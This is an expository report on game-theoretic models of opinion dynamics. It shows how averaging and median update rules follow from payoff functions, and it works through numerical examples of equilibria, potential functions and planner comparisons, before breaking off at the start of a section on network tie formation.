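# Game-theoretic opinion dynamics: deriving opinions and network ties from payoff functions

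## What it means to start from payoffs

Game-theoretic opinion dynamics is the study of how people in a network choose the opinions they state and the contacts they keep, when each person does whatever leaves them best off. It draws on two older lines of work. Since the 1950s, psychologists, sociologists and statisticians have written rules for how people's opinions move towards those of the people around them. Economists, mostly since the 1990s, have modelled friendships, alliances and trading links as choices people make because the links benefit them. Payoff-based models treat both opinions and ties as choices of this kind, so the same kind of calculation can produce both.

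### Nodes, ties, opinions and payoffs

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node, or agent, is one person, firm or state. A tie is a mutual or one-way connection between two nodes. *The Economics of Social Networks* (Jackson, 2005) gives an example of each: a marriage between two Florentine families ties both of them, whereas a research article can cite an older one that does not cite it back. A tie can also carry an influence weight, written $w_{ij}$, which is how much node $j$'s stated view counts for node $i$. If Ana listens to her sister twice as closely as to her neighbour, the sister gets a weight of 2 and the neighbour 1.

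In these models, an opinion is usually a number. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the formats in use, from yes-or-no votes through five-point survey scales to any point on a line. Points on a line suit payoff models best, because the distance between two views is then meaningful. Most of the models also give each node two opinions. The intrinsic opinion, $s_i$, is the fixed view a node holds privately, and the expressed opinion, $z_i$, is the view it states and can change. An employee who privately wants no compulsory office days, but says "one" in the meeting, has $s = 0$ and $z = 1$. Starnini and colleagues point out that people also exaggerate their views in public when they are negotiating.

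A payoff function is a formula for how well off a node is, given its own choice and everyone else's. (A cost is a negative payoff.) *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to messaging apps. Someone has five friends, two on app A and three on app B. Each friend she can reach adds 1 to her payoff on B and $1 + \alpha$ on A, where $\alpha$ measures how much better A is. Joining A gives her a payoff of $2(1+\alpha)$, and joining B gives her 3. A is therefore a best response, meaning a choice that maximises her payoff while the others stay put, when $\alpha$ is at least one half.

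In a Nash equilibrium, every node is already playing a best response, so no one gains by switching alone, but the outcome need not be good. The app game has a Nash equilibrium in which everybody uses A and another in which everybody uses B. The second is an equilibrium even when A is much the better app, because a person who switches alone reaches nobody.

### Two rules for averaging

The best-known rule of opinion change bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In each round, every node replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own current opinion and those of its neighbours:

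$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij} z_j,$$

where the weights that a node hands out, including the one it gives itself, add up to one.

Three colleagues are discussing how many days a week their firm should require in the office. Ana starts at 0, Ben at 4 and Cal at 1. Ben talks with both of the others, but Ana and Cal don't talk with each other. In each round, everyone moves to the average of their own number and the numbers they hear. After one round Ana is at 2, Ben at 1.67 and Cal at 2.5. After two rounds they are at 1.83, 2.06 and 2.08, and they eventually converge to exactly 2. This is higher than the plain mean of the starting numbers, 1.67, because Ben's 4 counts for three sevenths of the result and the other two numbers for two sevenths each. Ben has more weight because two people listen to him, while only one listens to Ana or to Cal.

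Repeated averaging of this kind ends in agreement under fairly general conditions. One exception is a pair who each copy the other and ignore themselves: they swap opinions for ever. But agreement is also what makes the rule suspect. The sociologist David Krackhardt objected that "in the real world consensus is usually not reached", a line quoted by Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*

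The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed the standard repair. Each node goes on giving some weight to its intrinsic opinion, in every round, however long the talk lasts. In the form that Bindel and colleagues use, the intrinsic opinion has a weight of 1 and the sums run over the node's neighbours:

$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

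Suppose the three colleagues have intrinsic opinions of 0, 4 and 1, and every tie has weight 1. If they start by stating these opinions, the first round gives 2, 1.67 and 2.5, as it did under DeGroot's rule. The results differ from the second round on, because Ana now averages Ben's stated opinion with her original 0 instead of the 2 she has just stated. The three settle at 1.125, 2.25 and 1.625, closer together than they started but still in disagreement.

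Many authors write the same rule with a stubbornness parameter $a_i$, the share of the average that goes to the intrinsic opinion. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (2026) uses this version:

$$z_i^{\text{new}} = a_i s_i + (1-a_i)\sum_j W_{ij} z_j,$$

with the weights $W_{ij}$ rescaled to add up to one. Ben, who hears two people, has $a = 1/3$, and Ana and Cal have $a = 1/2$. The process settles whenever chains of influence run from every node to every other and at least one node has some stubbornness. A node with $a = 1$ never moves. As the weight on fixed views shrinks towards nothing, DeGroot's rule comes back, along with the earlier models of French and Harary, as Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, showed.

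### Rules first or payoffs first

Friedkin and Johnsen described their starting point as "social process rather than social equilibrium". Much of the field builds models this way, by writing down an update rule and running it to see what follows. Starnini and colleagues sort a large literature partly by the mechanism each model assumes, such as moving towards a message, moving away from it, or ignoring it when it comes from someone too different.

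Models of ties can also start from a rule instead of payoffs. The simplest, studied by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, connects each pair of nodes with the same probability, independently of every other pair. As Jackson explains in *Network Formation*, a large network consists of small fragments while nodes average fewer than one tie each. Just past an average of one, a single giant component appears that holds a sizeable fraction of all the nodes. The model reveals this threshold, but it gives nodes no preferences and so doesn't explain why a node would keep a tie. *A Model for Social Network Formation* (2015) criticizes this omission.

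Starting from payoffs means specifying what each node wants and what it may do, then deriving its behaviour from that. For opinions, this can produce exactly the rule a modeller might otherwise have assumed. Bindel and colleagues showed that a Friedkin–Johnsen update is the best response of a node whose payoff falls with the squared distance of its expressed opinion from its intrinsic opinion and from its neighbours' opinions. For ties, the modeller asks which connections people would choose to make and keep. Jackson's Florentine example shows why this is needed. In the 1430s the Medici held an unusually central place in the marriage network of the city's leading families, and patriarchs had arranged those marriages partly as political alliances. A model that draws the marriages at random can be used to measure how unusual the Medici's position was, but it doesn't represent the planning that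 produced it.

This report calls the payoff-first approach *top-down* because the modeller starts from a principle, that each node does as well as it can, and derives the particular opinions and ties from it. The term doesn't mean that anyone in the network is in charge. Economists would more often speak of a microfoundation, meaning that a pattern in the group follows from its members' choices; the subtitle of *Evolution of Social Networks* (2015) is "A Microfounded Model". De Grauwe (2010), in *Top-Down versus Bottom-Up Macroeconomics*, instead calls a model top-down if its agents understand the entire system, and bottom-up if none of them do and all follow simple rules. Ana, who looks only at Ben, would be bottom-up in his sense even if a modeller had derived her averaging from a payoff.

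Even when a payoff function merely reproduces the averaging rule, it can give a reason to expect behaviour to change when circumstances do. Starnini and colleagues mention that people may average opinions to combine information, to conform under pressure, or to ease the discomfort of disagreement. The rule looks the same in all these cases, but if statements were made anonymous, the pressure to conform should fade while the information would remain as useful as before. To write a payoff function, the modeller must choose one of these motives or a definite mixture. The function also values opinions and ties on the same scale, so one can ask whether a friendship is worth the disagreement it brings.

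The approach also has drawbacks. Nobody observes a payoff directly, and few people calculate one before ringing a friend. Jackson replies to the second objection that people do respond to how enjoyable or worthwhile a relationship is, spending more time on the good ones and letting others lapse, and that this is enough to make the mathematics a fair approximation. The reply is sensible for friendships and stronger for trade agreements. Separately, *Evolution of Social Networks* criticises the earlier strategic models for concentrating on which networks are stable or efficient and explaining little about how a network gets there. Rule-first models describe that process well, and Jackson treats the two approaches as complements.

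### What is fixed and what is chosen

A payoff model must specify what the nodes can change. In the office example, the network is fixed and the nodes choose opinions. A model can instead fix each node's traits and let the nodes choose their ties, as *Strategic Origins of Network Structure* (2026) does. Its agents are of two types, and they shift their outgoing ties towards the type of partner that gives them a higher payoff. Four patterns can result: ties within each type, ties between the types, and two arrangements with a core of one type and a periphery of the other. Which pattern appears depends only on how the payoffs rank, not on their exact sizes.

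Opinions and network ties can also change at the same time. People adjust their views toward their friends' and drop friends over disagreements, so a model of this process can't treat either the network or the opinions as fixed.

Persuasion and the choice of friends are easy to confuse because they produce similar patterns. If a survey finds that friends agree about politics, they may have persuaded each other, chosen friends who already agreed, or both. In a model of opinions on a fixed network, persuasion is the only available explanation for the agreement. Starnini and colleagues suggest choosing a simplification by comparing how quickly ties and opinions change. If ties change much more slowly than opinions, the network can be treated as fixed. If opinions are closer to lasting convictions, they can be treated as fixed traits while ties change. When the two change at similar speeds, neither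 simplification is safe.

The optimising can be done by the nodes themselves or by a planner. In a Nash equilibrium, each node maximises its own payoff given the others' choices. A planner is an imagined outsider who chooses everyone's opinions to minimise the social cost, which is the sum of all nodes' costs. Suppose Dee has an intrinsic opinion of 0 and Eli has 1, they are joined by a tie of weight 1, and both have the squared-distance cost described above. In equilibrium they state 1/3 and 2/3, at a total cost of about 0.44. The planner would have them state 0.4 and 0.6, at a total cost of 0.4. The equilibrium cost is higher because Dee ignores the benefit to Eli when she moves towards him, and Eli likewise ignores the benefit to her. A weaker planner might control only the ties, as when a social media site changes whose posts its users see, and people would still choose their own opinions.

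The planner's answer can depend on parts of the payoff function that don't affect behaviour. Suppose that Dee also dislikes hearing a high number from Eli, whatever she says herself. Her own number does not affect this discomfort, so her best response and the equilibrium stay the same. But the planner takes her discomfort into account and would now lower Eli's stated number. Two payoff functions can therefore predict the same behaviour but imply opposite recommendations, and no record of what Dee and Eli said would show which one is right. A model's fit to behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an outcome is wasteful, because that judgement also relies on a part of the payoff function that the fit did not test.

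### The modeller's order of work

A payoff-based model starts by specifying what each agent cares about and who bears which cost. Small choices here can matter a lot. *Optimal Networks with Accumulative Costs and Bidirectional Communication* (Larrosa, 2026) modifies an earlier model in which agents bear a cost to open connections that bring them information. In the modified model, information flows both ways along a connection, but the agent who opened it still bears the cost. The only strict Nash equilibrium, one in which any agent who deviates ends up worse off, is now a line in which every second agent bears the cost of the ties to both neighbours.

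The modeler must also specify which moves are permitted, such as whether a node can cut a tie on its own, whether a new tie needs the consent of both nodes, and whether Ana may state any number or only whole days. Larrosa notes that the noncooperative approach requires defining only the available strategies and the payoff functions.

The modeller next picks a solution concept, which defines when an outcome counts as settled. Nash equilibrium works well for opinions, since each person controls what they say, but when ties need mutual consent it counts too many networks as settled. In Jackson's example, everyone simultaneously announces whom they are willing to connect to. If no one names anyone, no single person can gain by naming somebody, so the empty network is always a Nash equilibrium, however valuable the ties would be. Models of mutual ties therefore usually use pairwise stability,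 which allows two people to agree on a tie together.

The modeller then checks the equilibrium by holding everyone else fixed and recomputing each node's best response, which is often just arithmetic. Ben's best response is $(4 + 1.125 + 1.625)/3 = 2.25$, which is what he was already saying. The modeller should also ask whether other equilibria exist, and whether people who revise their choices step by step would reach this one. Ye and colleagues stress that classical game theory describes the equilibria and assumes that nobody revises. The app game has at least two equilibria, so a modeller cannot predict which app a town will use from the payoffs alone and also needs to know where the town started.

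The last step is to compare the model with data, which should include facts that the modeller did not use to choose the payoffs. A common test is clustering, the share of a node's contacts who are also in contact with each other. Jackson reports clustering of 0.11 for a portion of the web, against an expected 0.0002 if the same number of links had been placed at random, so a model with independent random ties fails this test. Payoff models face harder tests, such as explaining why clustering is 0.45 among physicists and 0.09 among biologists in the co-authorship networks that Jackson compares. To explain this gap by the costs and benefits of collaboration, a modeller has to find a difference between the two fields' payoffs that would produce it, and then find independent evidence for that difference.

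## Writing a payoff function for opinions

When the network is fixed, a node has only one thing to choose, the number it states. The standard payoff for this choice is the negative of a cost with two parts:

$$c_i = (z_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2.$$

The first part grows as node $i$'s stated opinion moves away from its intrinsic opinion. The second grows as its stated opinion moves away from those of its neighbours, and it grows faster for neighbours with larger influence weights. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of 2 adds four times as much as a gap of 1 with the same weight.

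### From the cost to the averaging rule

To find the best response, hold everyone else's statements fixed and set the derivative of the cost to zero:

$$2(z_i - s_i) + 2\sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j) = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $z_i$ and dividing gives

$$z_i = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}},$$

which is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The second derivative is $2(1 + \sum_j w_{ij})$. It is positive whenever the weights are not negative, so this point is the one and only minimum. Each round of averaging is then a round in which everybody plays a best response to what the others have just said. Bindel and colleagues call this optimising "myopic", because nobody thinks ahead to how the others will react.

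Dropping the first part of the cost, which ties a node to its intrinsic opinion, leaves only the discomfort of disagreeing with others, and the same steps give DeGroot's rule. The weight that a node gives itself in that rule fits in if its own last statement counts as one of the opinions it hears. Any number that everybody states is now a Nash equilibrium, since nobody then bears any cost. The starting opinions, rather than the payoffs, therefore determine where the group ends up.

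### Solving for everyone at once

Fay, Gus and Hal live in a row of houses, and the council has asked what share of the parking spaces on their street should give way to trees. Fay privately wants 0, Gus 1/2 and Hal 1. Gus talks with both neighbours, Fay and Hal never talk with each other, and both ties have weight 1. In equilibrium, all three best responses must hold together:

$$x_F = \frac{0 + x_G}{2}, \qquad x_G = \frac{1/2 + x_F + x_H}{3}, \qquad x_H = \frac{1 + x_G}{2}.$$

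Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives $x_G = (1 + x_G)/3$, so Gus states 1/2. Fay then states 1/4 and Hal 3/4.

Substitution becomes tedious with a thousand nodes, but the conditions are linear, so a matrix can hold them all. The matrix, $L$, is the network's Laplacian. Its diagonal entry for each node is the total weight of that node's ties, and its entry for each pair $i$ and $j$ is $-w_{ij}$. Multiplying a list of opinions by $L$ gives each node's total weighted disagreement with its neighbours. The equilibrium conditions become $(L + I)x = s$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the solution is

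$$x = (L+I)^{-1}s.$$

For the three neighbours,

$$L + I = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 3 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (L+I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the inverse adds up to one, so every stated opinion is a weighted average of all the private opinions. Fay's stated opinion is five eighths her own private opinion, two eighths Gus's and one eighth Hal's, although she never speaks to Hal. If Hal's private opinion changed from 1 to 0.2, Fay would state 0.15 instead of 0.25.

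Repeated averaging reaches the same point without any matrix. If the three start by stating their private views, they reach it in one round because the example is symmetric. The table shows a harder start, with everyone at 0.

| Round | Fay | Gus | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.444 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 0.231 | 0.481 | 0.731 |
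| Equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

From round 2 on, each person's remaining gap shrinks to a third of its size every two rounds. The final total cost is 3/8, slightly more than the 1/3 that a planner could achieve. A later section discusses this difference.

### The potential function

There is another way to see why the neighbours settle. Consider one function for the whole street,

$$\Phi(z) = \sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{ties}} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2,$$

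which counts each tie once. If Fay moves from 0 to 1/4 while Gus stays at 1/2, her own cost falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The function falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which is the same drop, because the terms that don't involve Fay stay put. The same holds for any person and any move, so $\Phi$ is a potential function. People who revise one at a time, each reducing only their own cost, therefore always move downhill on one shared surface. The surface is a bowl with a single lowest point, and that point is the equilibrium. The social cost has a different lowest point because it counts each tie twice, once for the person at each end.

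This works only if the weights are symmetric, so that Fay counts as much for Gus as Gus does for Fay. Suppose that Ida listens to Jon with weight 1, Jon ignores Ida, and both privately hold 0 and start there. Ida moves to 1, which raises her cost by 2. Jon moves to 1, which raises his by 1. Ida goes back to 0, and her cost doesn't change because she is now as far from Jon's view as she was from her own. Jon goes back to 0 and saves 1. The changes in the movers' costs add up to $+2$, so a potential function would have to be 2 higher at the same point where it started, which is impossible. If Jon listened to Ida with weight 1, the four changes would be $+2$, 0, 0 and $-2$, which sum to 0.

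*Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) gives the general test, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved. For smooth payoffs, a potential exists exactly when the effect of $j$'s choice on $i$'s marginal payoff equals the effect of $i$'s choice on $j$'s marginal payoff. Here these effects are proportional to $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$, respectively.

Rescaling people's costs can hide the symmetry in their weights. In the version of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a stubbornness parameter, Fay gives Gus a weight of 1/2 and he gives her 1/3. These weights differ only because the modeller has divided each person's cost by a different constant. Multiplying each cost by its constant restores the symmetry and the potential function without changing anyone's best response.

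With one-way ties and non-negative weights, $L + I$ still has an inverse, so an equilibrium still exists, and repeated averaging still converges. But the modeller can no longer find the equilibrium by minimising one function, and the proofs become harder. A weaker form of this shortcut can still work. Zenou and Zhou show in *Network Games Made Simple* that rewriting the equilibrium conditions gives many network games a "best-response potential", even when their best responses are not linear.

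### How much a distant view should count

The square in the cost is a choice, and it has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, point out that under averaging, the pull of an opinion is proportional to its distance, so the most outlandish speaker pulls hardest. One person who moves far enough can drag everybody else to any position. They replace the square by a general power $p$,

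$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}|z_i - z_j|^p,$$

and interpret the cost as cognitive dissonance, the psychologists' term for the discomfort of holding views that clash. A power above 1 makes people more sensitive to distant opinions, and a power below 1 makes them more sensitive to nearby ones. Knowing of no accepted theory that favours either, they choose $p = 1$.

With $p = 1$ the best response is a weighted median. Moving one step to the right brings a person one step closer to everyone on the right and one step further from everyone on the left. This reduces the weighted sum of distances as long as more than half of the weight lies to the right, so the person stops where neither side has more than half. *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Cheng and Mei, 2026) gives an example in which someone hears the opinions 0, 0.4 and 1 with weights of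 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.5 and the weighted median is 0.4. If the third speaker says 10 instead of 1, the average rises to 3.2 and the median stays at 0.4.

When $p < 1$, the best response is always one of the existing opinions, and it can be an extreme one. Someone who hears 0, 0.4 and 1 with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 states 0.4 under the median rule, but with $p = 1/2$ the best response is 0. This person does better by agreeing fully with one camp than by standing partway between two. *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics* (2025) finds that $p > 1$ leads to much the same behaviour as DeGroot's rule, whereas with $p < 1$ the opinions may never settle, as a six-person example demonstrates.

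Replacing squares with absolute distances also changes the opinions a group can end up with. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal keep their intrinsic opinions but measure every gap by its absolute size. Fay is now indifferent between all numbers from 0 to 1/2, because each step towards Gus takes her as far from her own intrinsic opinion as it brings her closer to his stated one. If people move only when they gain by it, the three stay at 0, 1/2 and 1. Everyone stating 1/2 is also an equilibrium, as is every arrangement in between, so the model now has infinitely many equilibria instead of one.

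Without intrinsic opinions, the median rule can keep groups permanently apart where averaging would bring them together. Kim and Lou are planning a joint holiday with another couple, Max and Nia. Kim and Lou initially want no days away, and Max and Nia want ten. Each person gives a weight of 0.6 to their partner and 0.4 to one member of the other couple, with Kim paired with Max and Lou with Nia. If all four average, the couples state 4 and 6 days after one round, 4.8 and 5.2 after two, and converge to 5. If all four take the weighted median, nobody changes their opinion, because each person's partner has most of the weight and already agrees with them. Mei and colleagues use the term *cohesive set* for a group whose members all give at least half of their weight to one another. Once such a group agrees, its opinion doesn't change under the median rule. In Mei and colleagues' simulations,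 extreme opinions survived mainly in small clusters of people with few contacts.

If Kim alone averages and the other three take medians, Max and Nia stay at ten. Kim drifts towards them, and Lou, who gives Kim most of the weight, follows, so all four end at ten. This fits a condition that Cheng and Mei prove for mixed populations in which everyone keeps some weight on their current opinion. Such a population reaches agreement from every starting point exactly when the network doesn't contain two separate groups that each resist outside influence. A group resists if its averagers give all their weight to insiders and its median-takers give at least half of theirs. One person willing to compromise can therefore guarantee agreement, though the holiday example suggests that everyone may settle on the other side's opinion.

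Predictions are harder to compute under the median rule. Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues prove in *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2022) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network is certain to end in lasting disagreement, so no known method does this efficiently for every large network.

Another option is to let the pull vanish beyond some distance. Di Mare and Latora (2007), in *Opinion Formation Models Based on Game Theory*, derive such a cut-off from a two-person game. Each player can keep their opinion, adopt the other's, or meet in the middle. A player gains $b$ for keeping their own opinion and loses $c$ for moving to the middle, and each compromise brings both players a bonus of $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Both players compromise when $d$ is below $1/(b+c)$, and otherwise both keep their opinions. With $b = c = 2$,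 people more than 0.25 apart never influence each other. This reproduces a rule that Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues had earlier assumed directly. The derivation explains the cut-off only in part, because the bonus that shrinks with distance is also an assumption, made to ensure that close opinions meet. Without it, both players would keep their opinions at any distance.

### Averages against medians in a guessing experiment

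Mei and colleagues tested the median rule on data from earlier online experiments. Groups of six anonymous people answered 30 questions under time pressure. In some experiments they guessed how many dots of a certain colour an image contained, and in others what share of an image was a certain colour. Each question ran for three rounds, and after each round everyone saw all six answers and could change their own.

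The researchers predicted each person's third-round answer from the second-round answers, using either the average of the six or their median. When several numbers qualified as the median, they took the one closest to the person's current answer. Both rules weighted all six answers equally because the participants were anonymous. For the dot counts, with 71 people from 18 experiments and 2,130 predictions, the median rule's typical error was 7.1 per cent, which was 46 per cent lower than the averaging rule's. For the colour shares, with 55 people and 1,650 predictions, the median rule's typical error was 50 per cent lower. Predicting the second round from the first gave similar results.

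Neither rule had a parameter to tune, so the median rule can't have won through flexibility. The median version was still more accurate when the researchers let participants keep some weight on their current or initial answers, which suggests that it didn't win only because it lets people in the middle of the group stay where they are while averaging moves nearly everyone. The setting probably favoured the median, though, because hasty guesses about dots are sometimes badly wrong and sensible people discount wild guesses. The participants were also strangers answering factual questions, with no friendships at stake. The experiment is strong evidence against averaging as a general description of how people revise their opinions, but weaker evidence about neighbours who will have to live with one another's views on parking.

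### Opinions from a fixed list

Many statements can't be averaged. A voter who wavers between two candidates can't vote for a point in between. Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, study a cost for such cases:

$$c_i = a\, d(s_i, z_i) + (1-a)\sum_j d(z_i, z_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two options on the list, the sum runs over the node's neighbours, and $a$ is the weight on the node's own preference. With two options, the best response is a weighted majority vote in which the node's own preference counts as $a/(1-a)$ neighbours.

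If $a = 0.6$, a person's own preference counts as much as one and a half neighbours. Suppose three friends all prefer option A but say B. Each bears a cost of 0.6 for not stating their preference, but switching alone to A would cost 0.8, because it would mean disagreeing with two friends at 0.4 each. So all three keep expressing a view that none of them holds. Chierichetti and colleagues compare this to a superstition that everyone professes and no one can easily disown. It can't happen under the quadratic cost, where people can change their stated opinions in small steps instead of choosing from a fixed list. If everyone has the same intrinsic opinion, each person can move a little towards it and the others then follow, so they all end up stating it.

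The potential function carries over, again with each tie counted once. Since the list is finite, some combination of choices minimizes the potential, and that combination is an equilibrium because no single change can lower the potential further. If people switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually stop, because each switch lowers the potential and there are finitely many combinations. They may stop at a poor equilibrium, as the three friends do.

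### A wish to differ, and a limit on extremes

Some people want to sound unlike certain neighbours. The simplest way to model this is to give those neighbours negative weights, so that distance from them lowers the cost. Suppose Dee privately holds 0 and Eli 1, and each gives the other a weight of $-1/4$. The best responses are $x_D = -x_E/3$ and $x_E = (4 - x_D)/3$. In equilibrium both exaggerate their private opinions, with Dee stating $-0.5$ and Eli 1.5.

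At a weight of $-1/2$, each still has a best response to whatever the other says, but no two statements are best responses to each other. Dee answers Eli's 1 with $-1$, Eli answers with 3, Dee with $-3$, and so on without end. At weights of $-1$ or below, neither has a best response, because the gain from moving further away always outweighs the cost of leaving one's own view. A modeller who allows negative weights must therefore check the total weight on each node and check that an equilibrium exists. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) avoids the problem by limiting how much conformity can matter compared with honesty. Its conformity parameter runs from $-1$ to 1, with negative values for people who oppose their reference group, and the game has a unique equilibrium.

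Wankhede, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents*, stop the escalation by adding a penalty on extreme positions, so that the payoff becomes

$$U_i = -\frac{w_i}{2}(z_i - s_i)^2 - \sum_k \frac{w_{ik}}{2}(z_i - z_k)^2 - \frac{z_i^4}{4r_i}.$$

The penalty is meant for opinions about how much of some resource to spend, where $r_i$ measures how much the person has. Suppose someone with $w_i = 1$ and no friends to consult privately thinks a bicycle is worth 10. She would state 9.2 if $r_i$ is 1,000, 6.8 if it is 100 and 3.9 if it is 10. The penalty grows with the fourth power of the opinion, so it eventually outweighs any squared term and keeps opinions bounded whatever the network. With $r = 100$, Dee and Eli at weights of $-1/2$ no longer move apart without limit and have an equilibrium at about $-3.3$ and 4.0. However, the best response is no longer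 an average, so the matrix formula doesn't apply. Two people's opinions may also cycle instead of settling if the antagonism between them is strong enough.

It is less clear how often people shift their opinions away from other people's. In *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) allow people to avoid one another's actions but keep all influence between opinions positive, because the evidence for negative influence is limited. In their example of a choice between two restaurants, a friend's praise makes one more appealing, and a crowd at the door makes it less so.

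### Payoffs that join opinions to actions

The restaurant example involves two choices, what to say and where to eat. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combines both in one payoff with four terms. A person gains by taking the same action as others, and loses by stating opinions far from theirs, by departing from an initial prejudice, and by taking an action that doesn't match their own opinion. In simulations, the model reproduces the broad pattern of a study of student drinking at Princeton in the 1990s, where students kept up a custom because they misjudged what the others thought of it. The joint payoff still has a potential function, but a weaker kind that only has to rise whenever a person raises their own payoff by changing their choice. The proof requires mutual ties and the same parameters for everybody.

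Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas*, use a public goods game in place of the wish to match others. Each player can pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all players. With four players and a factor of 3, a contributor gets back only 3/4 of the 1 she pays in, so a player who cared only about money would never contribute. Suppose a player has no prejudice and puts a weight of 0.2 on money, 0.4 on agreeing with her contacts' opinions and 0.4 on consistency between her action and her opinion. Her best response is then to contribute when her contacts' average support for contributing, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.75. At an average of 0.7 she keeps her money and states a support of 0.35, and at 0.8 she pays in and states 0.9.

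Under plain averaging, a change of 0.1 in what she hears could move her statement by at most 0.1. Here it moves it by 0.55, because her action flips and her opinion follows. Davidson and colleagues also note that her action depends on the others' opinions but not on their actions. They suspect this comes from the simple form of the game, in which a contribution earns the same return however many others contribute.

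### Many payoffs behind one rule

It is tempting to read the argument from cost to rule backwards, and conclude from people's averaging that they feel the quadratic cost. This doesn't follow. Let $t_i$ be the weighted average that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule prescribes for node $i$. Completing the square turns the quadratic cost into

$$c_i = \Big(1 + \sum_j w_{ij}\Big)(z_i - t_i)^2 + K_i,$$

where $K_i$ depends on the intrinsic opinion and on what the neighbours state, but not on $z_i$. Only the squared term affects what the node does. It can be multiplied by any positive constant, or the square can become a fourth power or an absolute value, and the best response is still $t_i$. The term $K_i$ can become anything at all. Dee's discomfort at high numbers from Eli, which changed the planner's advice but not her own behaviour, was a change of this kind. Bramoullé and Kranton describe this whole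 family for games with linear best responses. A payoff in the family has one part that is highest at the target and falls away equally on both sides, plus any function of the others' choices. Limiting people to certain answers, such as whole numbers, doesn't tell the members apart either, because under all of them a person picks the permitted answer closest to the target.

In equilibrium, each of the three neighbours is exactly at their target, so the squared term is zero and all of the remaining cost, 1/8 each, is in $K_i$. Deleting $K_i$ leaves the equilibrium opinions at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 but changes the calculated social cost from 3/8 to zero.

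A wish for information and a wish to conform can even lead to the same statement. Suppose the question is factual, such as how many cars park on the street overnight. Fay only wants to be right and doesn't mind disagreeing with Gus. If she regards their guesses as equally reliable and independent, her best estimate is the average, which is also what a conformist with a weight of 1 would say. The median rule has the same ambiguity. Mei and colleagues derive it from cognitive dissonance but note that it also fits extremeness aversion, people's tendency to pick the middle option from an ordered set.

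Telling such payoffs apart requires pushing people off their targets. Suppose someone pays Fay for each unit by which she raises her number. If her cost is $2(z - t)^2$, she moves a little for a small reward and further for a larger one. If it is $2|z - t|$, she doesn't move until the reward exceeds 2 per unit, and then she goes as far as she can. Observing ordinary conversation provides no such push, which is partly why payoffs are hard to estimate, as a later section describes.

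### Whether anybody minimises anything

The objection that few people calculate their payoffs applies to conversation as much as to friendship. People repeat what they heard last, give way when they are tired, or say what they always say, rather than calculate the squared gap between two opinions. Di Mare and Latora concede that real interactions don't in general match the ideal of rational players with complete information.

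The usual reply is that people need only behave *as if* they were minimising. The economist Milton Friedman's classic illustration is an expert billiard player who plays as if he had worked out the equations of motion. In opinion models, the reply is sound as far as calculation goes, because averaging a few numbers is easy and gives the same result as minimising the quadratic cost. Even averaging isn't always necessary. The agents in Wankhede and colleagues' model never work out a best response. They only keep shifting in whatever direction improves their payoff, and they still reach the one equilibrium unless some of them are strongly antagonistic. People also don't need to know the potential function to move in a direction that lowers it.

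The reply holds only if the predictions of behaviour are accurate, and in the guessing experiments people behaved much more as if they were minimising absolute distances than squared ones. When Mei and colleagues added personal parameters for inertia and attachment to first answers, the fit improved, but the fitted values weren't stable over time. This makes them hard to interpret as a person's lasting preferences, even if the equations predict well.

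The reply also means that the payoff function no longer measures how well off people are, as it seemed to. If the cost is merely a device for deriving the averaging rule, Fay doesn't suffer a loss of 1/8, and the sum of such losses across the street doesn't measure anything that anyone feels. Di Mare and Latora would judge the equilibrium concept by whether it gives insight into how opinions form. That standard is reasonable for a model of behaviour, but too weak for advice about what people ought to say or whom they ought to listen to.

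## Deriving ties from payoffs

In the models so far, people chose what to say on a fixed network. Here they choose their ties, and their opinions are either fixed or left out. A person's payoff now depends on the whole network, since a tie between two others can bring that person news or take up a friend's time. Which networks last depends on these payoffs and on the modeller's choices about who may create a tie, who bears its cost and how far its benefits reach.

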